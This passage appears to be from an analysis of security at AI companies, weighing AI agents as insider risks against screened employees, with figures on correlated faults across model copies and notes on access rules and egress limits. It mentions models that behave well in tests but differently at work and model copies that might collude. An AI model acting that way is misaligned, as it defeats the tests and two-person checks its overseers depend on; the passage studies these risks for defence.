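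The memo calls the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people, but a company cannot screen the two in the same way. Staff screening can cover debts, relatives and former employers, none of which a model has. A model is easier to check in other ways, because a company can put it through the same situation thousands of times and record everything it does. The company can also cancel its access immediately. However, a model might behave well in a test and differently at work, so the test results may be misleading.

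Copies of one model also tend to share the same faults. Suppose that one model in a thousand is malicious and that a test catches 70 per cent of those. A company running 2,000 copies of a model that passed would have about 0.6 malicious workers on average, roughly the same as with 2,000 screened employees. But while the employees would usually include no malicious workers or just one, there is a chance of about 3 in 10,000 that all 2,000 copies are malicious. Two copies of the same model would therefore be a poor choice for the two-person rule. *Closing the AI Security Gap* similarly warns companies that use AI to assess the risks of their own models that the models might collude.

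The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked rules for what AI agents may do third in importance, one place above confidential computing. An agent that writes code or reads error messages rarely needs to read the weights, and a company can deny it that access without first deciding whether to trust it. Egress limits apply to both agents and people, but they will be harder to keep low if thousands of agents have legitimate reasons to send data out.
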